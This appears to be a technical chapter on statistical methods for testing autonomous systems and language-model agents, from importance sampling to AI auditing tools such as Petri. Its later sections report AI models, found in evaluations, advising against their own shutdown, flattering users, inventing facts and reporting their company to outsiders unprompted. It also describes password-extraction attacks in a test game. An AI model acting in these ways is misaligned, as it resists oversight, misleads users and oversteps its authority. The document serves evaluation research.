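| Car starts after | 0 s | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

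A simple surrogate model draws straight lines between neighbouring results. Its typical error at an untried time is

error = s × √(ab / (a + b))

where a and b are the seconds to the nearest test on each side, and s measures how quickly the score tends to change. To estimate s, the tester squares each change between neighbouring tests, divides it by the seconds between them and averages the results. That gives s² = 1.5, so s is about 1.22. If the errors follow a bell curve, the predictions are:

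| Untried time | Predicted score | Typical error | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 | 0.87 | Under 0.01% |
| 3 s or 9 s | 2 | 0.87 | 1% |
| 5 s or 7 s | 1 | 1.06 | 17% |
| 6 s | 1 | 1.22 | 21% |

The sixth test should be at 6 seconds because the predicted score is less certain there than at 5 or 7, though it is no lower. If the test scores −0.5, refitting the model raises the chance of failure at 5 and 7 seconds to 39%, so the tester tries those next. If it scores 2, that chance falls to about 4%.

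This cycle of fitting, choosing and refitting is called Bayesian optimisation. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which predicts a value and an uncertainty for every untried point and can handle several conditions at once. The straight-line model is a simple Gaussian process, and most others fit smooth curves. All of them rely on similar conditions giving similar results. If the robot failed only when the car started between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds, the search would probably never test that range. It is also hard to measure how similar two passengers' messages are, so the method suits the booking agent's waiting times better than its conversations.

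A surrogate can also show which tests to skip. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Jodat, 2026) gives an example in which the surrogate's typical error is 2. If the predicted score is 8, the likely range is 6 to 10, so the program records a pass without running the test. If the prediction is −1, the likely range of −3 to 1 includes both passes and failures, so the program runs the test and refits the surrogate. The program fits seven types of surrogate and uses whichever is currently the most accurate. In trials on 12 requirements, an average of 1.4% of the recorded results were wrong. Because the range is based on an average error, many predictions are further off than it allows, so a tester should still run any skipped test whose failure would be serious.

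### Searching for the boundary

Some testers look for the performance boundary, where a small change in conditions turns success into failure. If the robot passes at 4 seconds and fails at 6, a boundary lies between them. Each test at the midpoint halves the gap, so five tests narrow it from 2 seconds to about 0.06. Engineers then know how close ordinary conditions are to that boundary.

With more conditions, the boundary becomes a line or a surface, and the search needs a model. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. The system fits a Gaussian process to simulated missions and picks new ones where the predicted score changes steeply or the model is uncertain. Without the uncertainty criterion, it would keep testing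 the first boundary it found. A clustering algorithm then groups the missions that lie along the same boundary.

In one example, an underwater vehicle must reach a goal about 2 kilometres away and return before its battery runs out. The search varies the positions of three obstacles, each 400 metres across. The vehicle turns back when it estimates that the remaining route is too long for its battery, so moving an obstacle slightly can change whether it reaches the goal. On mathematical test problems with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many tests as an evenly spread sample.

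Mullins and colleagues found that going from two conditions to three greatly increased the number of tests needed. Six numbers describe the obstacles' positions, so the boundary has five dimensions, and a grid with ten points along each dimension would require 100,000 tests. The search therefore finds a useful set of boundary cases but doesn't map the whole boundary.

*Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, a University of Maryland dissertation, describes how this system helped design field tests that a real underwater vehicle then carried out at a naval test site in Keyport. It also describes training a model to imitate the vehicle's control software, so that simulations can run faster than real time. The model adds a second approximation, because a boundary found this way is the model's and may differ from the real software's.

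Skipping predictable tests can be a better use of a budget than boundary search. Jodat compared ways of collecting tests from which to learn rules that predict failures, using 16 requirements for six systems. The rules were 83% accurate on average when predictable tests were skipped, 76% and 78% with two methods that concentrated on the boundary, and 72% with random testing. One rule was that an aircraft's autopilot fails to reach its altitude if the nose points down and the throttle is low. The aircraft's handbook already rules out climbing in that state, so a tester can leave it out of further runs.

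### The gap between a proxy and the real system

A failure in simulation may come from the simulator rather than the system being tested. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two.

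In one study, researchers counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three of their simulators. When they searched with one simulator, 47% of the failures were valid. This rose to 70% when they searched with two at once and favoured scenarios on which both agreed, and to 65% when they ran separate searches and combined the results. Running every scenario twice takes a lot of computing time, so they also trained a model to predict disagreements and skip those runs. This produced about as many valid failures and found the first one sooner. But three simulators can share a simplification, such as tyres that grip too well, so even a valid failure needs a test on the real car.

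### Correcting a proxy's average

A biased simulator can still improve an estimate of how well the real system performs. Suppose a tester runs four scenarios with a real robot and in a simulator, and records how far the robot stays from people:

| Scenario | Real distance | Simulated distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 4 m |
| B | 5 m | 6 m |
| C | 6 m | 8 m |
| D | 7 m | 10 m |
| Average | 5 m | 7 m |

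The tester then simulates 36 other scenarios, drawn in the same way, and their average is 6 metres. The simulator is too optimistic, but it also shows that A to D were easier than usual, by 1 metre. The real average of 5 metres is therefore probably too high as well. A control variate is a second measurement used to make this kind of correction:

corrected average = R − β(P − Q)

Here R is the real average, P is the proxy's average for the same scenarios, and Q is its average for the others. Both sets of scenarios come from the same source, so P and Q have the same expected value and the correction is zero on average. The simulator's optimistic bias affects P and Q equally and cancels out.

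The multiplier β controls how much to trust the proxy. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best value from the variance of the corrected average, which measures how much it would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise. With n paired scenarios and k simulated ones, this is

variance = (Var(real) − 2β Cov + β² Var(proxy)) / n + β² Var(proxy) / k

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far the real and proxy results rise and fall together. A larger β removes more of the luck in choosing the paired scenarios but adds more of the proxy's own variation. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best balance:

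β = k/(k + n) × Cov / Var(proxy)

In the example, Cov / Var(proxy) is 0.8 and k/(k + n) is 36/40, so β is 0.72. The corrected average is 5 − 0.72 × (7 − 6), or 4.28 metres.

Putting the best β back into the variance gives

variance = Var(real)/n × (1 − k/(k + n) × ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between real and proxy results. In the example ρ² is 0.91, so the variance falls by 82%, as if the tester had run about 23 real tests instead of four. Four pairs are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably, so a real campaign would need many more.

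Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, applied this method to a driverless car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 real drives plus 781 simulated ones estimated the average as precisely as 807 real drives. Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulated drives limited the precision, and adding more would have improved it.

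For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.6, but training the model used some of the 200 real trials. They equate the benefit to 38% more real tests, but the variance fell by only about 6%, which is equivalent to adding about 13 real trials.

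*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) applies a similar correction to robot arms, with confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples. The correction reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25%, but in one example the simulator was too inaccurate to help. When simulations are plentiful, this version effectively keeps β close to 1. If real and simulated results vary equally, that makes the estimate worse than using real trials alone whenever their correlation is below 0.5. Choosing β from the data would shrink the correction instead.

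### Finding failures with paired systems

A better average does not tell the tester which scenario to run next. In August 2026, researchers at MIT and NVIDIA adapted the correction to find failures. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use both a surrogate and a proxy:

1. Run a few random tests on the target, the system whose failures matter, and fit a surrogate to the results.
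2. Pick out untried scenarios that are far from earlier tests or fall between groups of them.
3. Predict how badly the target would do in each, by applying the control-variate correction to similar scenarios.
4. Sort the predicted failures into groups, run one from each group on the target, and refit the surrogate.

The third step uses the surrogate's predictions in place of real results because few tests have been run on the target. The proxy can make those predictions less variable but cannot remove the surrogate's bias, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge.

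They tried the method on four tasks:

| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's route (nuPlan) | Playback of recorded traffic | Simulation with traffic that reacts |
| Picking up a drink can with a robot arm (SIMPLER) | Simulator | Simulator with different visuals and added visual noise |
| Following speed commands (four-legged robot) | Simulator | Real robot |
| Detecting vehicles in images (KITTI) | Synthetic copies of the scenes | Real images |

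The budget was 170 target tests for route planning, 70 for the arm and 30 for the four-legged robot. Each budget included 10 or 20 initial random tests. The baselines were random testing, a Gaussian-process method that also combines cheap and expensive tests (BAMS), a search for the worst predicted scenario in each group, and the new method without its second step.

Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as the strongest baseline, but the detailed results for two of the tasks show smaller gains. In route planning, about 32% of the new method's tests revealed a failure, compared with 21–23% for random testing. With the four-legged robot, about 60% did, compared with 50% for BAMS. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which appeared in about 20% of the new method's tests and none of BAMS's, although these figures are averages of only two repetitions.

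The proxy contributed almost nothing in route planning. When Parashar and colleagues removed it, the share of tests that revealed a failure rose slightly, from 32% to 35%, while the failures became slightly less varied. The correlation between the proxy and the surrogate was only about 0.15 where failures occurred. For a related measure on the same driving data, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 across all intersection scenarios. This suggests that a proxy's correlation can be weaker among failures than in ordinary driving, so testers should check it among failures too.

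On the vehicle-detection task, where the correlation was about 0.5, the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed a failure to 24%, from 14% when using the same number of predictions from the surrogate alone.

### Simulators that disagree with themselves

A simulator can also give different results for the same test. Jodat ran 200 randomly chosen tests ten times each, or 100 for the slower network system, and called a test flaky unless all ten runs gave the same verdict:

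| System | Flaky tests |
|---|---|
| Aircraft autopilot | 0% |
| Driving software on a single road | 1.5% |
| Home network traffic | 11% |
| Neural network driving on a single road | 33% |
| Driving software in a town | 21–79%, depending on the requirement |

The aircraft model gives the same result every time because its developers fixed the random numbers behind its wind and turbulence. The driving simulator's results can vary because small differences in timing can change which images reach the software, and other cars and traffic lights add more variation. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios run in CARLA, another driving simulator, were potentially flaky.

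A test that fails 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving mixed results in ten runs, so these rates do not mean that most tests are about equally likely to pass or fail.

Random variation limits how useful a proxy can be. If half the variance in a simulator's scores is random, their correlation with the real results cannot exceed about 0.71, however realistic the simulator is. Averaging four runs of each scenario raises that limit to 0.89 but takes four times as much simulation. It makes sense to repeat mainly the tests whose scores are close to the pass/fail boundary, since a little noise is unlikely to change the outcome of the others.

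### When a proxy costs more than it saves

A proxy's value depends on both its correlation with the real system and its price. If a proxy run costs a fraction c of a real run, the control-variate formula gives the lowest possible cost of reaching a given precision:

cost compared with real tests alone = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√c)²

Suppose the airline needs the precision that 1,000 runs of the booking agent would give. At ten cents a run, they would cost $100. A smaller model costs one cent a run.

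| Correlation | Lowest cost with the proxy |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | $110 |
| 0.5 | $105 |
| 0.7 | $88 |
| 0.9 | $52 |

If the correlation is below about 0.58, the airline would do better without the proxy. The airline can estimate the correlation from its first paired runs, but it needs a fair number of them. If 30 pairs show a correlation of 0.5, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.73, so using the proxy could either waste money or save a modest amount.

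Luo and colleagues point out that results from an earlier version of a system can also serve as the proxy. This suits an adaptive agent because the airline has already paid for the old runs. If the new procedure's scores correlate at 0.9 with the old ones and there are plenty of old results, the airline needs about 19% as many new runs for the same precision. A major rewrite could destroy that correlation, so the airline has to measure it again after each one.

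A proxy's usefulness for finding failures depends on what share of its failures also occur in the real system. Suppose the booking agent fails in 2% of random cases, so finding one failure takes about 50 runs, or $5. The smaller model fails in 4% of cases. If the real agent also fails in a quarter of those cases, finding one real failure takes about 100 proxy runs and four real ones, which cost $1.40. If the real agent fails in only one in 25 of them, it takes 625 proxy runs and 25 real ones, which cost $8.75.

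Some failures never appear in the proxy. In the robot-arm task, Parashar and colleagues found scenarios in which the arm picked up the can in the proxy but failed in the target. A tester who ran only the proxy's failures on the real system would miss these, so part of the budget for real-system tests should go to scenarios that succeed in the proxy.

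## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A tester who has found a failure, on the real system or a proxy, still doesn't know how often it would happen in use. The share of tests that fail doesn't measure this if the tester chose the tests to cause failures. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) trained an adversary against ACAS sXu, a collision-avoidance system for small drones, and 97% of its runs ended in a near-collision. The adversary chose how aircraft turned, climbed and accelerated, so the 97% measures how reliably it could cause near-collisions. In ordinary flight, they could be extremely rare.

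A search may find only one of many possible failures, so the probability of that failure doesn't show how often the system fails. If disturbances vary continuously, the calculated figure is a probability density, which depends on the units. Measuring gusts in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second divides the density by 3.6 at every step, or by about 130 billion over 20 steps, although the risk is the same.

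### The error of plain random sampling

The simplest estimate comes from running n tests with disturbances as common as they are in use. If k of them fail, the estimated failure rate is k/n. For a true rate p, its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error, which for rare failures is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. Getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 100 failures, and 5% takes about 400. If the booking agent fails in 1 case in 10,000, seeing 100 failures takes about a million runs and costs $100,000. The 3/n rule takes far fewer runs but gives only an upper limit.

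### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in tests, then weights the results to estimate the real failure rate. Suppose the booking agent charges a passenger twice whenever two particular tool calls both time out. In real use, each call independently times out 1% of the time, so the double charge happens in 1 case in 10,000. The tester makes each call time out half the time, so a quarter of the test runs fail. Because each time-out is 50 times as common as in real use, each failure gets a weight of 1/50 × 1/50, or 0.0004. The estimated failure rate is 0.25 × 0.0004, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the real rate. About 300 runs give a 10% relative error.

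The general formula follows from one step of algebra. Let p(x) be the probability of the disturbances x in real use, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is

μ = Σ f(x) p(x)

summed over all possible disturbances. If the tests draw x from another distribution, q(x), multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ f(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) p(x)/q(x) over tests from q. With n such tests, the estimate is therefore

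estimate = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The formula is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every disturbance that can cause a failure. The ideal q would produce only failures, in their true proportions. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one test would be enough, but constructing this q requires already knowing the failure rate.

Now suppose the disturbance is a single number, such as the error in a sensor reading, that follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The system fails when the number exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4 instead, half the runs fail, and the weight of each is

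p(x)/q(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x − 4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x)

A failure at 4 gets a weight of 0.00034 and a failure at 5 gets 0.000006, because the more extreme value is much rarer in use. To find the error, the tester needs the average squared weight, counting passes as zero. This works out as e¹⁶ times the probability of exceeding 8, which is 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about 5.5 times μ². Subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 4.5 for a single run. Dividing by 0.1² gives the number of runs for a 10% error:

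| Tests drawn from a normal distribution centred on | Runs that fail | Runs for a 10% error | Cost at ten cents a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (real use) | 0.003% | 3.2 million | $320,000 |
| 4 | 50% | 450 | $45 |

### A falsely low estimate

The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails below −3.5, which has a probability of about 23 in 100,000, so the true failure rate is about 26 in 100,000. A tester who draws only from the distribution centred on 4 would get a value below −3.5 about once in 31 trillion runs. The 450 runs would therefore still give an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, about an eighth of the true rate, with an error of 10%.

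The tester could not detect the mistake from the results. The formula is still correct on average, but only because the one run in 31 trillion would have a weight of at least 3.6 billion. A tester who knew about both failure modes could get a 10% error with about 680 runs by drawing half the tests around 4 and half around −3.5.

Lipkis and Agogino warn that these estimates tend to be too low, and are consistently too low when the adversary has only partly learned to cause failures. They tested their own method on a simulated aircraft drifting in gusts as it lands, for which they could calculate the failure probability exactly. It was about 0.40 in a trillion. Ten million weighted runs gave an estimate of 0.33 in a trillion, which is 19% too low, but the standard error was 0.14 in a trillion, so the shortfall could be due to chance. Random sampling would have needed about 2.5 trillion runs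 to produce a single failure.

As a safeguard, they draw a small share of disturbances from the real distribution, which limits how large the weights can become. They also suggest running a separate set of ordinary random tests. In the example with two failure modes, 15,000 random runs would produce about four failures, whereas the false estimate implies only about one failure in every two such sets. That check would cost $1,500, far more than the estimate, but could reveal a failure mode the tester didn't know about.

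### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method, which can search for failures, can also choose the sampling distribution for an estimate. It looks for the q closest to the ideal one by minimising

−Σ f(x) p(x) log q(x)

For a normal distribution of fixed width, the solution is to centre q on the average failing disturbance, weighted by p(x)/q(x). At first there may be no failures to average, so the method starts with an easier target. In the example with one failure mode, the steps are:

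1. Draw from the real distribution and keep the highest tenth, which are above 1.28. Their average is 1.76.
2. Draw around 1.76. The highest tenth are now above 3.04, and their weighted average is 3.32.
3. Draw around 3.32, where a quarter of the runs exceed 4 and fail. Their weighted average is 4.23, which becomes the final centre.

With 1,000 runs per step, finding the centre would take 3,000 runs, still only about a thousandth of what plain sampling needs.

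For a language model, the tester has to make a rare kind of reply more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does this by changing the model's internal activations as it writes. To correct for this change, it weights each reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. It uses the cross-entropy method to set the strength of the change, how much to mix in the original model's probabilities, and when to switch back to the original model. The tests included estimating how often models flattered a user or invented facts. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary replies would have a 95% chance of containing no example.

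The comparison is weakest for the rarest behaviours, because the reference was 10,000 ordinary replies per question, which would contain only about one example of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an airline renting a commercial model would not have. An estimate for one question is weak evidence about other wordings of it, because ordinary rewordings sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

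### Runs with many steps

Importance sampling is harder for long runs because each run's weight is a product of ratios, one per step. If the tester alters every step, the weights can vary so much that a few runs determine the estimate.

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) introduced an influential method for testing driverless cars. The surrounding cars drove normally except at critical moments, when a trained adversary changed their behaviour. The importance-sampling ratio is 1 at every unaltered step, so the weights stay manageable. The training also left out uneventful moments, which contain almost no information about crashes. The paper reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving, including tests of a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it.

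Later work let the sampling distribution depend on the state of the system at every step. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) train a neural network that takes the current state and gives a distribution for the next disturbance. It learns from simulated runs, favouring those that fail or come close and are likely in real use. The table shows the average error for four simulated systems, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each:

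| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Random sampling would need well over a million runs to match the 9% error for the car.

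The pendulum can fall to the left or right, but the cross-entropy method used the same distribution at every step. It learned to push in only one direction, missed the other failure mode, and produced estimates less than half the true rate. The ten estimates agreed closely with each other, so repeating the method would not have exposed the mistake. The state-dependent version pushed the pendulum whichever way it was already leaning, and its estimates were 4% too low on average. This error is smaller than the uncertainty in the reference value, which came from 10 million random runs with about 200 failures.

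### Splitting a rare failure into likelier stages

Splitting avoids altering the disturbances. It breaks a rare failure into stages and estimates the chance of reaching each from the one before:

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 given stage 1) × … × P(failure given the last stage)

Suppose the booking agent charges a card for a fare that is at least 60 minutes old in 1 run in 100,000. The tester divides the test into five stages by choosing a series of fare ages, ending at 60 minutes, so that a tenth of the runs that reach one age go on to reach the next. Whenever a run reaches one of these ages, the tester saves a copy of the whole case, then starts the next stage's runs from those copies with new random events.

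With 4,500 runs per stage, each stage adds 0.9/(4,500 × 0.1), or 0.002, to the relative variance. The five stages together add 0.01, and the square root of that gives a relative error of 10%. This takes 22,500 partial runs instead of 10 million full ones. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but copies of the same case share a history, so a real campaign would need more runs.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, copy some of a model's replies while it is still writing them. Suppose 100 half-written replies each have a weight of 0.01, and the model's internal activations suggest that two of them may lead to the rare behaviour. The program replaces those two with 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduces the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. The total weight is still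 1. If only five replies end in the behaviour, all of them copies, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the replies, but poor grouping makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient than plain sampling, which needs about a million replies to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000. The tester can also reuse the same replies if the definition of failure changes, whereas importance sampling may fail in that case because it concentrated its samples on failures under the old definition.

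The choice of method also depends on whether underestimating or overestimating is worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that importance sampling over input texts often finds no text that triggers the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero. They instead apply splitting to the internal activations of small models. Their method was less biased than the strongest alternative, but the alternative did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An airline may reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate when a failure could cost passengers money.

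### Bayesian safety validation

A surrogate model can also make an estimate cheaper. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, choose three new tests in each round: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, and one in a region where it predicts failure. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in use, though the first two do so less as testing continues. After the last round, they calculate the share of real conditions in which the surrogate predicts failure:

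failure rate ≈ Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here g(x) is 1 where the surrogate predicts failure and 0 elsewhere, and the sums cover a grid of 250,000 conditions.

One study tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The simulated images varied in the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 images, or 57%, but its estimated failure rate in use was 0.58%. Random testing would have produced about six failures in 999 images, and would have needed about 17,000 images to estimate the failure rate with a 10% error. The study's estimate settled after just over 400 images.

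The method's error was below 1% on three artificial problems with known answers. Nobody knows the true rate for the runway network, and the estimate relies on the surrogate being right about conditions between those tested. Like other surrogate-based methods, the method becomes harder to use as the number of conditions grows.

### Forecasting from small samples

All the methods so far try to produce the rare failure or something close to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from cases in which the failure may never have happened. Each request has its own chance of causing a failure, and a few requests usually have much higher chances than the rest. The method measures the chance for each request in a small test set and predicts the highest chance in a much larger set.

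To do this, it converts each chance p to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise by a roughly constant amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Suppose an airline measures the chance that its agent invents a discount. The first two rows come from tests and the last two from the line:

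| Requests | Highest expected chance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | −1.65 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | −1.36 |

The last row is the forecast for the riskiest request, and the overall failure rate is a separate calculation. If the average chance of an invented discount is 1 in 50,000 across 100,000 requests, the airline should expect two of them, even if no single request is very risky.

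Jones and colleagues tested whether models would assist with misuse, using 900 requests to forecast the highest chance that a model would help with any single request among 90,000. In these tests, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 would count as accurate if the truth were 1 in 100. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a separate test, they forecast how likely a model was to choose self-serving answers to multiple-choice questions, such as advising against changes that would briefly shut it down, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

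Measuring how likely a failure is can take a lot of compute. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword. This takes a single pass through the model but misses other wordings with the same meaning. Measuring the behaviour itself takes many replies per request, though the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues could reduce the number needed.

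The forecast also assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Even when they do, a small test set can miss a rare kind of request. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studied this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Especially effective attempts to extract the password made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the smaller set will therefore usually describe only the weaker attempts.

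They found a similar problem with real prompts. They took prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. This weakens the case for relying on the method, because Jones and colleagues had used prompts that a language model wrote from a fixed set of instructions, and real requests are probably more varied.

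Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. They tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training on a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety. Importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures, so a rough forecast may be the better choice when a failure could do real damage even during a test.

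### What the estimates lose after a change

If only the surroundings change, the passes and failures recorded during importance sampling are still correct, and the tester can reuse them by putting the new p(x) into the weights. In the example with failures above 4, suppose the standard deviation of the disturbance turns out to be 1.1 instead of 1. The failure rate rises from 3.2 to about 14 in 100,000, and the original 450 runs are enough to estimate the new rate with an error of about 9%. The tester can reuse a surrogate's predictions in the same way. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating conditions, and recommend learning these from flight data. But reweighting can't account for a kind of disturbance that no test included.

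The other two methods let the tester reuse less. A splitting estimate combines the system's behaviour with the surroundings at every stage, so the tester usually has to repeat the stages. A forecast needs a new set of requests. When Schwarzer and Niekum fitted the line to only the mildest kind of prompt and used it to forecast results for the other kinds, the squared error more than quadrupled.

Changing the system invalidates the recorded results, whichever method produced them. The tester can still reuse the sampling distribution by running the same 450 disturbances on the new version, which would cost the airline $45. This works if the new version fails in roughly the same conditions as the old one. If the change created a failure mode below −3.5, the tests centred on 4 would miss it, and the tester would need new random tests or a new search to find it. A surrogate has the same weakness,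 because it would keep predicting a pass in the new failure region until a test there failed.

If an agent rewrites its own procedure, an estimate of its failure rate applies only to the saved version that the tester ran, no matter how small the estimate's statistical error is.

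## Testing language-model agents with AI auditors and replayed conversations

Many search and estimation methods work best with numerical disturbances, but the booking agent receives free text, and writing thousands of realistic passenger requests by hand is slow. It is faster to have another language model invent a situation and play every part except the agent's, or to take conversations that real users had with an earlier version of the agent and have the new version respond to them.

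### From a seed instruction to a score

Petri, a leading AI auditor, is open-source software that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses one language model as the auditor and another as the judge, and calls the model under test the target. An audit runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a seed instruction, often a single paragraph, that describes a situation and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor makes a plan, writes the target's standing instructions, invents the tools it can use and sends the first message as the user.
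3. The target replies or calls a tool. The auditor then writes the user's next message or the tool's result.
4. If the target behaves well, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else.
5. When the conversation ends, the judge scores the transcript and cites the messages that support each score.

By default, an audit lasts up to 30 turns and the judge scores 38 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 10, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version. A full run uses more than 170 seeds, so it can take over 5,000 turns, but it usually finishes within a few hours.

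An airline might write the seed "See whether the agent waives a compulsory fee for a passenger who says a relative has died". The auditor would invent the passenger, the booking and every tool result, so no real booking would change. If the agent charged the fee, the auditor could roll back the conversation and have the passenger claim that staff had already promised a waiver.

Rolling back makes failures easier to find, but it also makes it harder to estimate how often they happen. If the agent gives in on 5% of independent attempts, an auditor that tries ten times will succeed in about 40% of audits. The airline would learn that passengers can talk the agent out of a fee, but not how often this happens.

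### What the first audits found

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, which covered behaviours such as deceiving users, flattering them, resisting shutdown and helping with harmful requests. Average scores for misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic made both Petri and the top-ranked model, and it acknowledged that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate that it was being tested complicated the comparison.

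The individual transcripts were more informative than the ranking. In some, the target worked for a fictional company, found evidence of wrongdoing in the company's documents and tried to report it to outsiders without asking anyone. When Anthropic changed one feature of the situation at a time, targets reported less often if their instructions gave them less freedom to act or if the company's leaders were not involved in the wrongdoing. Some targets also tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

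Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), released in January, added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges from different companies scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Using several auditors and judges reduces the influence of any one model, but the scores still come from only 181 situations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best this time, and most newer models improved on their predecessors.

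### How the seeds limit the results

An average Petri score depends heavily on which seeds the tester includes. If 10 of 181 seeds give the booking agent a chance to invent a discount, and it does so every time, it fails in 5.5% of audits. Adding 10 more such seeds raises the failure rate to 10.5%, although the agent has not changed. For this reason, Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models on the same seeds.

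Such comparisons can be reliable when the difference is large. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used Petri to compare ordinary models with versions whose ability to refuse requests had been removed. With every reliable pairing of auditor and judge, the altered version scored worse for concerning behaviour over 99% of the time. Two successive versions of a booking agent would differ far less, so telling them apart would take more runs.

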